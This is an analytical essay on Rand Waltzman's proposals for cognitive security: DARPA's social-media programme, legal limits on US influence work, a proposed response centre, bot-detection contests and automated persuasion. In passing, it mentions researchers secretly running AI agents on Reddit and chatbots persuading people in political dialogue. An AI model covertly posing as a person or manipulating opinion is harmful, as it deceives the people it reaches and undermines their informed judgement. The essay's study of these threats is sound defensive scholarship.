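# Rand Waltzman's proposals for defending democracies against AI-enabled manipulation

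## Waltzman's diagnosis of the problem, 2011–2015

Rand Waltzman is an information scientist who ran a social media research programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research arm, from 2011 to 2015. He later worked at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. His central claim is that democracies defend their computers but neglect the people who use them. He called the missing defence cognitive security, meaning the protection of individuals and groups from manipulation through the information they receive. From 2015 he pressed the US government to build that defence. He first proposed a research centre, and later also asked for a review of the laws he thought stood in the way. He formed these views before AI systems could produce persuasive essays or realistic videos on request, but his 2011 call for research proposals already listed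 bots and automated content generation among its topics.

Waltzman worked in artificial intelligence before he turned to social media. He began his career at Teknowledge, an early commercial AI company, taught computer science at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and was chief scientist of a Lockheed Martin laboratory. After DARPA he went to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and then to RAND, where he became deputy chief technology officer. This career summary comes from *#1 Rand Waltzman on Cognitive Security*, the Information Professionals Association's page for an interview in which he discusses how he coined the term "cognitive security". He co-founded the association, so the claim that he coined the term is more or less his own.

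### The DARPA programme

DARPA opened the Social Media in Strategic Communication programme in July 2011. In its call for proposals, *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011), the agency estimated the cost at $42 million over about three years. Waltzman writes in *The Story Behind the DARPA Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) Program* that additions brought the total to about $50 million over four years, and that the researchers published more than 200 papers, none of them based on classified work.

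Waltzman justified the programme with an incident in which rumours about where a certain person was staying spread on social media, and people began calling for an attack on the place. Officials who happened to be watching saw the crisis build and put out messages that dispelled the rumour, and nobody attacked. Waltzman argued that they had been lucky. He wanted tools that would let an operator do this systematically, and he set researchers four goals: to track the spread of ideas and deceptive messages, to recognise the structure of persuasion campaigns across different sites, to identify the participants and their intent and effect, and to counter an adversary's campaign with messages of their own.

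The fourth goal drew attention immediately. Rawnsley (2011), in *Pentagon Wants a Social Media Propaganda Machine*, described the programme as an attempt to get better at both detecting and conducting propaganda. In DARPA's own summary, *SMISC*, researchers counter deception "with truthful information". The two descriptions are compatible, because a tool that can identify messages that will displace a rumour can also identify rumours that will displace a true report. Waltzman conceded in 2015 that people could use these techniques ethically or unethically.

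DARPA also required researchers to certify that they had not collected personal information about US participants in breach of federal privacy rules, and suggested running experiments inside a closed network of 2,000 to 5,000 people who had agreed to take part. The programme produced 200 papers under these restrictions, which is relevant to Waltzman's complaints about restrictions elsewhere. The number of papers is little evidence of whether anyone could use the results to defend a population. Waltzman thought the effort was small, comparing its one-time $50 million with an annual budget of more than $300 million for Russia's RT. That comparison is loose, since one sum funded research and the other covered a broadcaster's running costs.

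### What cognitive security adds to cybersecurity

Waltzman based his account of the problem on the Pentagon's definition of the information environment as all the people, organisations and systems that collect, process, spread or act on information. Cybersecurity protects the systems, but an attacker can also target the people directly.

In *A Center for Cognitive Security*, a draft proposal from 2015, Waltzman listed three ways in which the new field of cognitive security would differ from computer security. It would deal with biases that large groups share, whereas computer security specialists who study deception usually worry about a few individuals, such as an employee whom a caller talks into giving up a password. It would study influence as an end in itself rather than as a means of getting into a machine. He also wanted the field to rely on formal models and measurement, because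 work on deception in computer security had been mostly qualitative.

An example he gave a Senate subcommittee in 2017 illustrates the contrast. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a server so many empty messages that it stops working. *Opening Statement of Rand Waltzman* compares this with a "cognitive" version from Russia's 2011 election. Demonstrators planned to organise a protest in Moscow's Triumfalnaya Square through Twitter, finding their instructions by searching for #Triumfalnaya. Pro-government forces used automated accounts to post about ten junk messages a second under the same tag. Twitter's servers handled the traffic easily, but the demonstrators could no longer find the instructions, and by Waltzman's account the operation collapsed. He told the senators that Twitter did not intervene because the flood broke none of its terms of service.

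Waltzman calls the attack itself cognitive hacking, a term with an older and narrower meaning. Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, in *Cognitive Hacking*, used it for an attack on a computer or information system that succeeds only if it changes what users perceive and do. Waltzman drops the requirement that a system be attacked. He considers the essential ingredient to be a "cognitive vulnerability", a claim that an audience will accept without much thought because it appeals to a fear or anxiety they already have. This makes the concept more useful, but it also makes it harder to decide what counts as cognitive hacking. Waltzman readily admits that propagandists have always exploited existing fears. He thought the change was that anyone could now reach a mass audience cheaply, measure how people responded, and hide who was doing it.

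His definition is also unclear about whether cognitive security includes influencing people. The term sounds purely defensive, but his 2015 draft describes a continual arms race to influence large groups as well as to protect them. The wider sense has remained in use. GAO's *Information Environment* (2022), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, quotes a University of Maryland laboratory's definition that covers both influence and protection from it.

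### Three cases

Waltzman relied on the same few incidents for years. He described two of them in the Information Professionals Association's *Weaponization of the Information Environment*, an essay he first published in September 2015.

In April 2013 a group took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely announced two explosions in the White House and an injury to President Obama. US shares lost roughly $136 billion in value and recovered it, all within about five minutes. Waltzman classed this as a mixed attack, since hijacking the account exploited a technical weakness and the message exploited the way markets would react. The attack shows that one false sentence from a trusted source can move a great deal of money before anyone checks it. But the attackers got their credibility by stealing an account, and ordinary cybersecurity is the defence against that. The $136 billion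 was a temporary swing in prices, and the quick recovery is, if anything, evidence that correction sometimes works. The figure also doesn't separate selling by frightened people from selling by trading programs.

The Indian case involved no hacking. In September 2013 somebody posted a video of two men being beaten to death, with a caption saying that the victims were Hindus and the mob Muslim. The caption misidentified the men, and the killing had not happened in India. In the essay Waltzman wrote that it took 13,000 troops to put down "the resulting violence". He gave a fuller account in his 2017 written testimony, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-426*. In that account, the trouble started when a Hindu girl complained that a Muslim boy had verbally abused her. Her brother and cousin reportedly killed the boy, and clashes between the two communities followed. The video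 appeared after the clashes had begun, while rumours that a mob had murdered the brother and cousin spread by telephone and online.

This is his best example of a cognitive vulnerability, because whoever posted the video needed to know only what people were ready to believe that week. But it is poor evidence of how much effect a video can have, because the violence had begun without the video, rumours were also spreading by telephone, and nobody can say how many of the 13,000 troops would have been deployed anyway.

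Waltzman's favourite story is about Operation Valhalla, in which a US Army special forces battalion fought members of Jaish al-Mahdi, a Shi'ite militia, in Iraq in March 2006. The soldiers killed 16 or 17 fighters, captured about as many, destroyed a weapons cache and freed a badly beaten hostage. Within an hour, before the unit was back at base, militiamen had returned and arranged their dead to look like unarmed men killed at prayer. They put out photographs and press releases in Arabic and English. The unit had filmed the whole operation and could disprove the militia's account, but the US military took almost three days to give its side. An investigation then kept the battalion out of action for 30 days.

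Reports from the time make the story a little more complicated. An Iraqi commander told Western reporters three days after the raid that his men had fought their way in and found weapons and instruments of torture, but no prayer mats. The freed hostage backed him up, according to Voice of America's *Iraqi Commander Contradicts Shi'ite Account of Deadly Raid* (2006). Shi'ite officials were among those he contradicted, so the accusation had backers well beyond the militia. According to an opinion column in National Review (2006), 20 bodies were laid out in a mosque nearly two miles away, American and Iraqi journalists were invited to look, and news agencies and broadcasters carried the claims. GAO retold the story in 2022 in much the same terms as Waltzman, though it described a joint US and Iraqi force and said only that "someone" had moved the bodies. It took its account from the same issue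 of the Army's journal *Military Review* that Waltzman refers his readers to, so it is not independent confirmation.

The main lesson still holds. A beaten force put a capable unit out of action for a month by publishing first, while the other side held back the evidence it had. Waltzman also calls the incident an early demonstration that adversaries could watch American audiences react in real time, but he doesn't describe the militia watching anyone's reaction. It is also unclear how much the internet contributed, if reporters on the spot and the news wires did much of the spreading.

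### The legal argument

Waltzman concluded from Iraq that adversaries could operate freely on the internet while law and policy paralysed the US government. He set out the reasons in October 2015 in *The U.S. Is Losing the Social Media War* (Waltzman, 2015), beginning with one subsection of federal law, 50 U.S.C. § 3093(f). As he reads it, the subsection effectively stops intelligence agencies from doing anything meant to influence American politics, opinion or media.

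He accepts that this made sense for print, radio and television. An agency that placed an article in a foreign newspaper, or broadcast from a foreign transmitter, had a fair idea of who would see or hear it. Online, a post written for readers in Baghdad may reach readers in Boston a minute later, and nobody can guarantee that no American will see it. Lawyers who demand that guarantee end up forbidding nearly everything, which Waltzman says they did. He adds that cautious legal authorities at the Defense Department applied rules written for intelligence operations to military work with quite different aims.

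Michael Lumpkin, who had led the State Department's Global Engagement Center, an office for countering foreign propaganda, shared Waltzman's factual premise. He told the same 2017 hearing that American and foreign audiences now often receive the same information at the same time. He noted that an IT consultant in Pakistan had tweeted about the raid on Osama bin Laden hours before the president announced it.

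The legal step in Waltzman's argument is weaker. Subsection (f) of the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* forbids only covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Subsection (e) defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role, and it excludes traditional military activities. The ban therefore depends on secrecy and intent. On the face of the text, a message meant for Iraqis does not become unlawful because an American happens to see it. The ban also would not have applied if the Army had released its film of Operation Valhalla under its own name. Waltzman gives no legal reason for the three-day delay, and slow clearance procedures would explain it just as well.

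Waltzman's complaint is that officials apply the rule too broadly, and a lawyer who fears a scandal may well do that whatever the text permits. If so, clearer guidance could be the remedy, without a change to the statute. Congress added the section in 1991, and none of the amendments listed in the April 2026 text changes subsection (f). The two amendments since Waltzman's article realigned some margins and replaced one word. Congress has been more active on military information operations. The defence act for fiscal 2020 included provisions related to leadership changes that GAO had recommended and the Pentagon had opposed.

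Waltzman also criticized the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs the records that federal agencies keep about individuals. He wrote that State Department lawyers interpreted this act and other statutes in a way that kept analysts from making any serious use of public social media. Under that interpretation, an analyst who identified a dangerous group from public posts and wrote down the result would be doing "intelligence collection" and would be subject to all the prohibitions that apply to it. He cites no provision of the act and no written legal opinion, so the only support for this claim is his own account as someone who had worked inside the government.

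He was still angry about it three years later. In a 2018 interview with Tamlin Magee of the technology site Techworld, he said that the Chinese, the Russians, Hezbollah and the Mafia all had unrestricted access to Americans' public social media data, "everybody except the United States government". He said staff at the Global Engagement Center could see only a sanitised version of the data, with users' names removed, and could not download anything directly, so they had to write messages without knowing who would read them. He added that having to put their name to everything they said handicapped them further.

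### The privacy objection

The obvious reply is that these rules exist to protect Americans from their own government. A single public post reveals little, but an agency that gathers someone's posts, contacts and opinions over several years can learn much more, even if every item was public. Waltzman described the work he wanted analysts to do as "identifying and profiling dangerous groups and individuals", and somebody in the government would decide who counts as dangerous. The ban on covert influence at home has a similar purpose, because voters cannot hold a government to account for messages they do not know it wrote.

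Waltzman knew from his own agency's history how strongly people felt about this. In January 2002 DARPA set up an office to run Total Information Awareness, a programme for mining data from across government agencies to catch terrorists before they struck. When Congress found out what it involved, he told Magee, "DARPA was almost shut down". His own programme started almost ten years later, and he said the affair still affected his work.

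Waltzman answered by pointing to Singapore, where John Poindexter, who had run Total Information Awareness, later helped build a similar system. Waltzman said approvingly that the Singaporeans had placed it in the prime minister's office and "had no issues with this kind of thing". This answers the claim that such a system is useless, but not Americans' worries about what it would do to American citizens. Magee noted that public pressure for privacy had grown after Edward Snowden exposed the scale of Western surveillance. Lumpkin, who had run an office under these constraints and had many complaints about bureaucracy, still told the Senate that Americans expect truth and ethics of their government, "and rightly so".

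Waltzman combines two demands that deserve separate answers. The first is that officials should be able to read whatever the public can read. Clint Watts, another witness at the 2017 hearing, said that he and his colleagues had traced Russian influence operations with "home computers and some credit cards", and it is hard to defend a reading of the law that leaves a government analyst less able to do this than a private citizen. Limits on what the analyst may store, and for how long, could meet much of the privacy concern. The second demand, that the government should be free to send unsigned messages, is much harder to grant. If Waltzman is right that nobody can keep an online message away from American readers, an unsigned message meant for foreigners will sooner or later be covert propaganda at home.

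## The 2017 plan: a Center for Cognitive Security and a review of the law

Waltzman and three other witnesses testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity on 27 April 2017. In his opening statement he asked for a Center for Cognitive Security and a study of the laws that he thought stood in the way. The transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Cyber-Enabled Information Operations* (2019) includes his written testimony, which RAND published separately as *The Weaponization of Information* (Waltzman, 2017). The written testimony describes the Center in more detail and adds a defence strategy for countries that Russia was targeting. He referred the senators to it for further details, but it gives none about the legal study, which he described only in a few sentences of his opening statement.

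### The Center's work

Waltzman first called for the Center in September 2015, in the essay that the Information Professionals Association later reposted. He worried then that America's adversaries would benefit more from his DARPA programme than America would, because the findings were public and US agencies faced legal limits on using them. A research centre alone could not have solved that problem, because it would not change what agencies may lawfully collect. By 2017 he had also proposed a review of the law.

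In 2015 Waltzman circulated a draft proposal for comment. It described the Center's purpose, the kinds of expert it needed and a long research agenda, but didn't include a host organisation, funding plan or response team. His 2017 testimony kept the description of the Center's purpose almost unchanged and added the practical parts. The Center would be a nonprofit inside a nongovernmental organisation with international credibility and close ties to governments, companies, universities and public interest groups. It would employ a core staff and pay other experts through grants and contracts while they stayed at their own institutions. He wanted people from marketing and political campaigning as well as psychologists and computer scientists.

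Most of the six functions Waltzman listed for the center are typical of a research institute. Experts from different fields would develop policies and strategies for cognitive security. They would set technology goals, which included evaluating commercial products and moving good research into practice, and draw up an agenda for further research. They would also write training materials, run workshops and conferences, and work with the technology's eventual users on tactics and procedures for applying it. The sixth function was a response team that would identify influence campaigns and send out alerts.

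That last item seems to conflict with Waltzman's statement to the senators that the Center "would not be operational", because a team that watches for live campaigns and issues warnings sounds operational in the everyday sense. He most likely used the word in the military sense, to mean running information operations. If so, the Center could announce that a campaign was under way but would leave any counter-campaign to others.

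The proposed center has a precedent in computer security. After the Internet worm, a self-replicating program, spread across the network in 1988, DARPA formed the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where Waltzman later worked. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) lists it among several teams that offered round-the-clock help. Waltzman didn't mention the team in his testimony, but it shows that a group outside government can help people under attack without carrying out attacks itself.

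The Center's warnings would have been harder to keep politically neutral than warnings about flaws in an operating system. An alert a week before an election that foreigners were behind a popular slogan would help one candidate and hurt another, and many of the people repeating the slogan would be citizens who believed it. Waltzman did not say how much evidence an alert would need or who would approve it. These gaps matter more than anything else in the design, because the Center would have had no power except its reputation.

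### Who would pay

Waltzman wanted the US government to pay all the Center's costs for five years while it looked for money from industry and other private sources. He gave no figure. He acknowledged that people might think Washington controlled the Center, which would hurt its credibility and make the government's motives look suspect. As an alternative, he suggested combining money from private foundations with support from international nonpartisan bodies such as the United Nations.

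The warning is sound, but the alternative is not much better. The United Nations is an organisation of governments, and Russia, whose campaigns the Center was supposed to expose, is a member. Industry funding is also a problem. Waltzman told Magee (2018) that corporations hire the same public relations firms as politicians do, and that contractors who work for foreign governments will work for anybody who pays. A Center that depended on corporate donations would have a reason to look mainly at foreign governments. It would probably be safest to have a range of donors, none of whom gave enough to threaten the Center.

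### The legal study

The study was to determine which laws and policies make operations in the information environment difficult or impossible, including problems over who has the authority to act, how the government can update those laws and policies, and what organisational structure the country needs to manage cognitive security. Waltzman suggested that a body such as the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range strategic studies, could do the work.

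The first two questions presuppose Waltzman's 2015 conclusion that the law is the obstacle. A researcher who asked only these would not learn what each rule protects, or whether officials had been reading it more strictly than its text requires. A Defense Department office is also an odd choice for deciding how far the law should restrain the Defense Department. Its staff would know the operational problems well, but a panel that included privacy lawyers could produce a list of changes more likely to pass Congress.

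Waltzman's best argument for the study came later in the hearing, during a discussion of recruitment. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought the government was losing talented people to Silicon Valley because of pay. Waltzman replied that young people join out of patriotism and then discover that lawyers and restrictions keep them from doing the job, which he called the central issue. He offered no figures, but the claim would be easy to test by asking people why they left.

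His third question is more open, and the government has partly answered it in its own way. The government has since appointed Shawn Chenoweth as the first Director of Cognitive Advantage, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Country's First Cognitive Advantage Chief*.

### The whole-of-nation approach and its maps

The strategy in the written testimony was for countries that Russia was already targeting, most of them NATO members. Waltzman thought each country should run its own defence, because it has to suit local institutions, culture and history. He called for a whole-of-nation approach that coordinates the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services, industry, the media, researchers, universities and citizens' groups.

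Waltzman proposed coordinating these defenders with an information map, which is software, backed by databases, that tracks which sources feed which audiences as the connections change. Users could query it about the current situation, then plan a response and adjust it. In a map of Russian operations, he listed the sources as the television channel RT, the news agency Sputnik, the Russkiy Mir foundation, internet trolls, companies under Kremlin control and political parties with Kremlin funding. The audiences were almost exactly the institutions he had listed as defenders. The institutions that Russia wants to influence would therefore have to do the defending, and they could use a map to see what information was reaching them and where it came from.

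Waltzman gave no worked example, but a case that Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute described at the hearing can serve as one. In the summer of 2016, RT and Sputnik promoted a story that Incirlik, an air base in Turkey that US forces use, was under attack. By Watts's account, there was only a small protest, and extra security because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was about to visit. An analyst would start with the two outlets, which the map already lists as sources, and follow the story through the accounts and websites repeating it to the readers taking it up. Suppose these readers are American military families and the audience of a few Turkish news sites. The analyst would look for whoever has the facts and whoever those readers trust. The base could supply live video, and a military newspaper and a Turkish broadcaster could carry it to the two audiences.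 Over the next few hours, the map would show whether the story was dying out in both places or whether one audience needed a different response.

These steps do not establish that the story is false, so somebody still has to call the base to check. A map also cannot easily distinguish a website that takes orders from Moscow from one whose editor was fooled by the story, and treating both as enemies would do harm.

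Watts, who had worked on US influence programmes since 2005, dismissed this kind of software, calling social media analysis packages "digital snake oil". He said monitoring systems had missed the Arab Spring, the rise of Islamic State and the Russian interference of 2016. Yet he too wanted the government to begin by mapping the Russian effort, online and on the ground. He wanted analysts to learn an adversary's habits first and then build small tools to detect them. Waltzman said adaptable maps already existed but named none, which makes his claim hard to check.

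The same data would help an attacker. In Waltzman's account, an attacker divides a population into communities, finds out who in each is most susceptible to which messages, and learns how ideas travel there and which stories dominate. The attacker then pushes a story that displaces the unwelcome one and adjusts it as reactions come in. Waltzman pointed out that a defender could use the technology for dividing up communities to detect such a campaign. Detection doesn't require a list of the most susceptible people, so a government could collect the data useful for defense without compiling that list, which is the most dangerous part. Waltzman did not make this distinction.

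Waltzman also did not explain his suggestion, made in a single sentence, that "a discreet US Special Operations Force" could support individual countries and coordinate among them. "Discreet" may be a mistake for "discrete", meaning separate, though it appears in both published versions. A separate unit that openly trained allied governments would raise few objections, but a hidden one would undermine Waltzman's call, in the same strategy, for ways to build trust between the defenders and the public. If voters in an allied country found out that American special forces had been secretly coordinating their newspapers and citizens' groups, RT could report it truthfully, and the damage to trust might outlast any campaign the unit had stopped.

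### The other witnesses

Watts told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the priorities should be task, talent, teamwork and technology, in that order. He thought that security clearances and mandatory training kept out the best people, many of whom didn't need access to secrets because influence happens in the open. He said he would hire people who had made fake news for advertising money before the 2016 election, since they would recognise it.

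Waltzman rejected whole-of-government efforts, in which every agency gets a side task and none has the authority or money to finish the job. He wanted a task force under a single agency. His criticism applies even more to a whole-of-nation approach, which adds newspapers and universities that no official can or should command. A single-agency task force and a whole-of-nation approach could still coexist if one agency led inside the government and outsiders cooperated only as far as they chose. Waltzman left the question of who should lead to his legal study.

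Watts also proposed that an agency independent of government should score news outlets for accuracy, and that sites such as Facebook and Google should show the score beside each story, like a nutrition label. When Senator Bill Nelson pressed him on how outlets would score, he guessed that RT would be 70 percent true, 20 percent manipulated truth and 10 percent false, and added that some mainstream outlets would not look very different. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because if a state propaganda channel scores about the same as an ordinary newspaper, readers cannot learn from the label who chose the stories or why. The label would work better against sites that appear overnight and publish invented stories, which he also had in mind. He also wanted the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to host official pages rebutting foreign propaganda about the US government.

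John Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), thought a government should speak first, so that people already know the true account when a false one arrives, because responding second is much harder. He cited Finland, where, according to an opinion article, Russian interference caused little concern because citizens understood Russia's methods and the government had a clear message. He also believed that people would have judged the NSA's collection of telephone records, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, more fairly if the agency had explained it beforehand. He may be right, but the NSA could not have explained the programme without giving up its secrecy. Speaking first is good advice for policies that a government is willing to discuss, but it helps less against an invented massacre like the one in Iraq, when the best a government can do is respond quickly.

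Michael Lumpkin wanted the government to coordinate its messages. Audiences at home and abroad now overlap, yet different people with different legal powers handle public diplomacy, public affairs and information warfare. The Global Engagement Center had a legal duty to lead the work against foreign propaganda, but he said it could only make suggestions to other departments. He wanted to give it a standing like that of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, and more money than its 2017 budget of under $40 million. Nelson objected that the government cannot coordinate the unruly debate of an election. Voters who distrust the government are also unlikely to believe its messages during an election, however well coordinated. Those voters might have believed Waltzman's Center or Watts's ratings agency.

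### The Information Environmental Protection Agency

Most of the hearing was about Russia. On 14 November 2017, Waltzman addressed a broader threat in a talk at the University of Central Florida titled "The Information Environmental Protection Agency". According to the abstract in UCF's *Rand Waltzman* (2017), sources at home and abroad were polluting the information environment on a massive scale, posing an existential threat to democracy.

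The comparison implies defending against domestic manipulators as well as foreign ones. People who live beside a dirty river don't care whether the owner of the factory upstream is a foreigner, and an environmental agency that inspected only foreign-owned factories would be useless. A few months later, Waltzman told Magee that fake comments traced to Russian websites need not come from the Russian government, since anyone can hire the contractors it uses. The notes to the MAD Warfare Podcast's *May the Best Story Win w Rand Waltzman* (2025) suggest that by then he considered the distinction between foreign and domestic propaganda a myth. This view is more realistic than the one he gave the Senate, but it makes his plan harder to carry out. A special forces unit has no legitimate role in countering an American public relations firm, and a response team that issued alerts about American politicians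 could easily lose its federal funding.

Waltzman almost certainly meant the agency in the title as a figure of speech, like his remark in a 2020 interview for the Information Professionals Association that the information threat resembles a chronic disease, which people can manage but not cure. The abstract gives the agency no powers, standards or penalties and moves on to the familiar case for cognitive security. The podcast notes from 2025 include his view that censorship fails and that displacing a false story with a better one might work. An actual regulator would have trouble limiting misleading political claims. Environmental agencies limit emissions by measuring them, and such claims have no equivalent of parts per million. In the United States, official limits on them would also run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

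In *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, the philosopher Buzzell (2023) extends the environmental comparison, arguing that governments should ask what a healthy information environment looks like before they decide what counts as a pollutant, and should prefer dealing with root causes to filtering out bad content piece by piece. Understood this way, environmental protection doesn't require an official to judge individual statements, but somebody still has to define health. Buzzell accepts that any definition will be tentative and need continual public debate.

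### Testing the plan's ethics

In *Automated Influence and the Challenge of Cognitive Security*, Rajtmajer and Susser (2020) discuss Waltzman directly and examine what security agencies might do about foreign campaigns aimed at their own citizens. They sort the possible responses by how much each one interferes. The mildest is to flag suspect material or add context to it. A stronger response is to remove the material or limit how many people see it. The most aggressive, which they call defensive manipulation, is to send the same audience counter-messages that may use the same clickbait and emotional tricks.

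The Center's alerts are a relatively mild intervention, but even flagging is difficult to automate. The detection tools of 2020 tried to separate true messages from false ones, but a message's origin often mattered more, and Russian operators often amplified things that real Americans had written. Rajtmajer and Susser expect that software would need people's posting histories and networks of contacts to trace that origin, including those of citizens who have done nothing wrong. Waltzman's information maps would intrude on privacy in the same way, which he did not mention. The maps could also lead to a shift that worries Rajtmajer and Susser, from adding context to choosing whatever context will sway people most.

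Just War Theory, the usual ethics of war, gives little guidance on when to go further. It allows war only as a last resort, and it requires that the good outweigh the harm and that soldiers distinguish fighters from civilians. Those rules are based on the assumption that war kills people. Since propaganda rarely does so directly, Rajtmajer and Susser argue, the theory could permit nearly every influence operation even though it forbids nearly every war. The rule about civilians also doesn't help when an army would be manipulating the same people it wants to protect.

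They argue instead, drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, that only a threat to society's existence could justify something as drastic as the mass tracking of phone calls after September 2001, and they doubt that even that threat did. They count Waltzman among those who see digital influence as a threat of this kind and who may therefore think defensive manipulation is warranted. They think the case is less clear and the bar for justifying such manipulation is very high.

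This is only partly fair to Waltzman. The 2017 testimony they cite never calls the threat existential, though the Florida abstract does, and in 2015 he wrote of the survival of the nation. In the testimony he treated displacing an unwelcome story as an attacker's technique and recommended the technology for detection. But he was at least tempted to use such techniques, since his 2015 research agenda included semi-automated writing of stories to counter an adversary's, and he complained to Magee that the Global Engagement Center had to sign its messages.

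He would need evidence of serious harm to meet such a high standard, and he supplied little. The incidents he relied on do not show a society close to collapse. Rajtmajer and Susser quote Facebook's estimate that 126 million people may have received content from pages linked to a Russian influence operation over two years, but the estimate does not measure how many people the content persuaded.

Rajtmajer and Susser don't specify how much evidence would be enough. Miller (2023), in *Cognitive warfare*, has since examined which defensive and offensive measures comply with moral principles. Still, if more intrusive measures need stronger justification, some parts of Waltzman's plan are much easier to defend than others. Public alerts that set out their evidence could be justified without an existential threat. Maps of citizens' contacts would need firm legal limits first, and nothing Waltzman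 told the Senate could justify a hidden military unit that coordinated an ally's media.

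## Detection research, platforms and public education

Waltzman's alerts and information maps would work only if someone could spot a manipulation campaign while it was still running. The 2015 draft in which he proposed the Center lists twelve research topics, about half of them on detection. He wanted software that could follow a meme (an idea or phrase that people copy and pass on) in real time, recognise deceptive messages, and identify organised persuasion campaigns. He also wanted better models of how messages spread, tools that could handle images and speech as well as text, and ways to track a story as it moved between social media, newspapers and television. Although the proposal emphasises measurement, the list includes no accuracy targets or priorities, which makes progress hard to judge.

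### The Twitter Bot Challenge

DARPA had already tested one part of this agenda. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-week contest that the agency held in February and March 2015 for teams from Waltzman's programme. The teams had to find "influence bots", automated accounts that pose as people to shift opinion on a topic. The bots came from a separate competition in late 2014, whose entrants had used them on Twitter against anti-vaccine activists. The company Pacific Social had logged everything, so the organisers knew which accounts were fake. They replayed a partly redacted record of 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets through a simulated Twitter. Six teams looked for the 39 pro-vaccination bots without knowing how many there were.

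A correct guess earned one point and a wrong one lost a quarter of a point. A team that found every bot also got a point for each day left in the contest. Sentimetrix, a company that the paper's lead author helped to found, won. It had found all 39 bots by day 16 of the 28-day contest, with one wrong guess in 40. The University of Southern California made no wrong guesses but took six days longer. Georgia Tech found 38 bots and wrongly named 56 other accounts.

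Sentimetrix's analysts first found four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts by hand. The teams' clues included stock photographs, nonstop tweeting for a whole day, and inconsistent profiles, such as a bearded older man using the name MaryJones17. The analysts then found 25 more bots by looking for accounts that resembled the first four or were linked to them. This works because a developer usually generates many bots from one program, and the bots follow one another to look popular. With 29 known examples, the company could train a standard classifier, which found the last ten. The three leading teams all concluded that machine learning was not enough by itself, because they had too few examples to train it on.

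The contest made detection easier than it is in practice, because teams learned immediately from a server whether each guess was right. Sentimetrix used four confirmed bots to find the other 35, but an analyst looking for a real Russian network gets no such confirmation. The scoring also penalized false accusations lightly. Georgia Tech lost only 14 points for 56 errors, but a platform that suspended accounts based on the same guesses would have been wrong more often than right.

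### The arms race

In 2017 Waltzman told the Senate that existing technology could identify Russia's bots and paid trolls, because the operators used fairly crude techniques on a large scale. He suspected the techniques were crude because hardly anyone was resisting the operators. If governments began to expose the campaigns, he expected an arms race in which the Russians would improve their methods and the defenders would respond.

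Bot detectors go out of date. *Its All in a Name* (2018), a paper on spotting bots by their account names, warned that new bots are likely to escape a classifier trained on old ones. In 2015, detection teams could look for stilted sentences like those of Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, but language models have since removed some of the clues available then. Clues in the timing of posts and in who follows whom don't depend on bad writing, so they should last longer.

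Propagandists have adopted AI tools. Morgan Wack of Clemson University and his team examined nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly.org, a Russian-backed propaganda site, published before and after its operators started using AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the site doubled its output and its articles stayed as persuasive as before. This supports Waltzman's expectation that the operators would improve, but not necessarily his explanation, because a tool that doubles output would appeal to them whether or not anyone was resisting.

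*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that X recently took down a network of 200,000 accounts. Platforms can evidently still find large networks, but the figure doesn't show how many they miss. To measure that, researchers need accounts they already know to be artificial, as the DARPA teams had. One possible source is a discontinued experiment in which researchers secretly ran AI agents on Reddit, the subject of *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). Using those accounts would be ethically uncomfortable because the forum's users had not agreed to take part.

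### The candidate with your face

Waltzman also expected persuasion to become automatic. In his 2017 testimony, he listed psychological findings that propagandists exploit: people are poor judges of what is true, take shortcuts when they have too much information, and more readily accept a claim that comes with evidence, even false evidence. He said an attacker could already apply such findings by hand with existing technology, and that full automation would come next. He concluded that the age of "mass customization" in persuasion had begun.

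Five years later, in an August 2022 Washington Post article, *Facebook misinformation is bad enough. The metaverse will be worse*, Waltzman (2022) described what customization might look like in virtual reality. He imagines a candidate giving a speech to millions of people in a virtual world. The software blends some of each viewer's features into the candidate's face, which makes each viewer like the candidate more, while the viewers think they are all watching the same person.

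The idea comes from experiments at Stanford. By Waltzman's account, researchers blended photographs of participants into pictures of real candidates and showed participants the blended pictures in a mock election campaign. Participants rated unfamiliar politicians more favourably when the faces resembled their own. They did not notice the blending even when 40 percent of their features had gone into the picture.

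Waltzman's claim that his scenario was "not speculation" is true only of the photographs. A moving, talking face in a headset is a different case, as is a politician whom voters already know. Someone who has watched a president for four years may notice the change, or may have opinions too firm for a face to alter. Waltzman had reasons to think virtual reality would make the effect stronger. One is presence, the feeling of dealing with other people directly rather than through a computer. Another is embodiment, the feeling that one's virtual body is one's own. People in virtual worlds also exchange glances and gestures, often without being aware of it.

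Waltzman proposed that researchers first review the psychology of virtual reality and work out which manipulation techniques are possible now and which soon will be. Engineers would then build technology to detect those techniques in use. As an example, he described an artificial character that would move around virtual worlds and send out a warning when it detected emotional manipulation.

The review would be inexpensive and useful. A single canary would miss the trick that opens the article because, like any viewer, it would receive only the version of the candidate made for it. Two canaries with different faces could detect the trick by comparing what they received. The company that runs the virtual world could check more easily, since its software draws every version, but it might also be the one selling the service to candidates. Waltzman did not say who should operate the canaries.

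These appear to be the last new proposals he has published, though he was still discussing propaganda on a podcast in 2025.

### Persuasion by chatbot

Automated persuasion has so far advanced furthest in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

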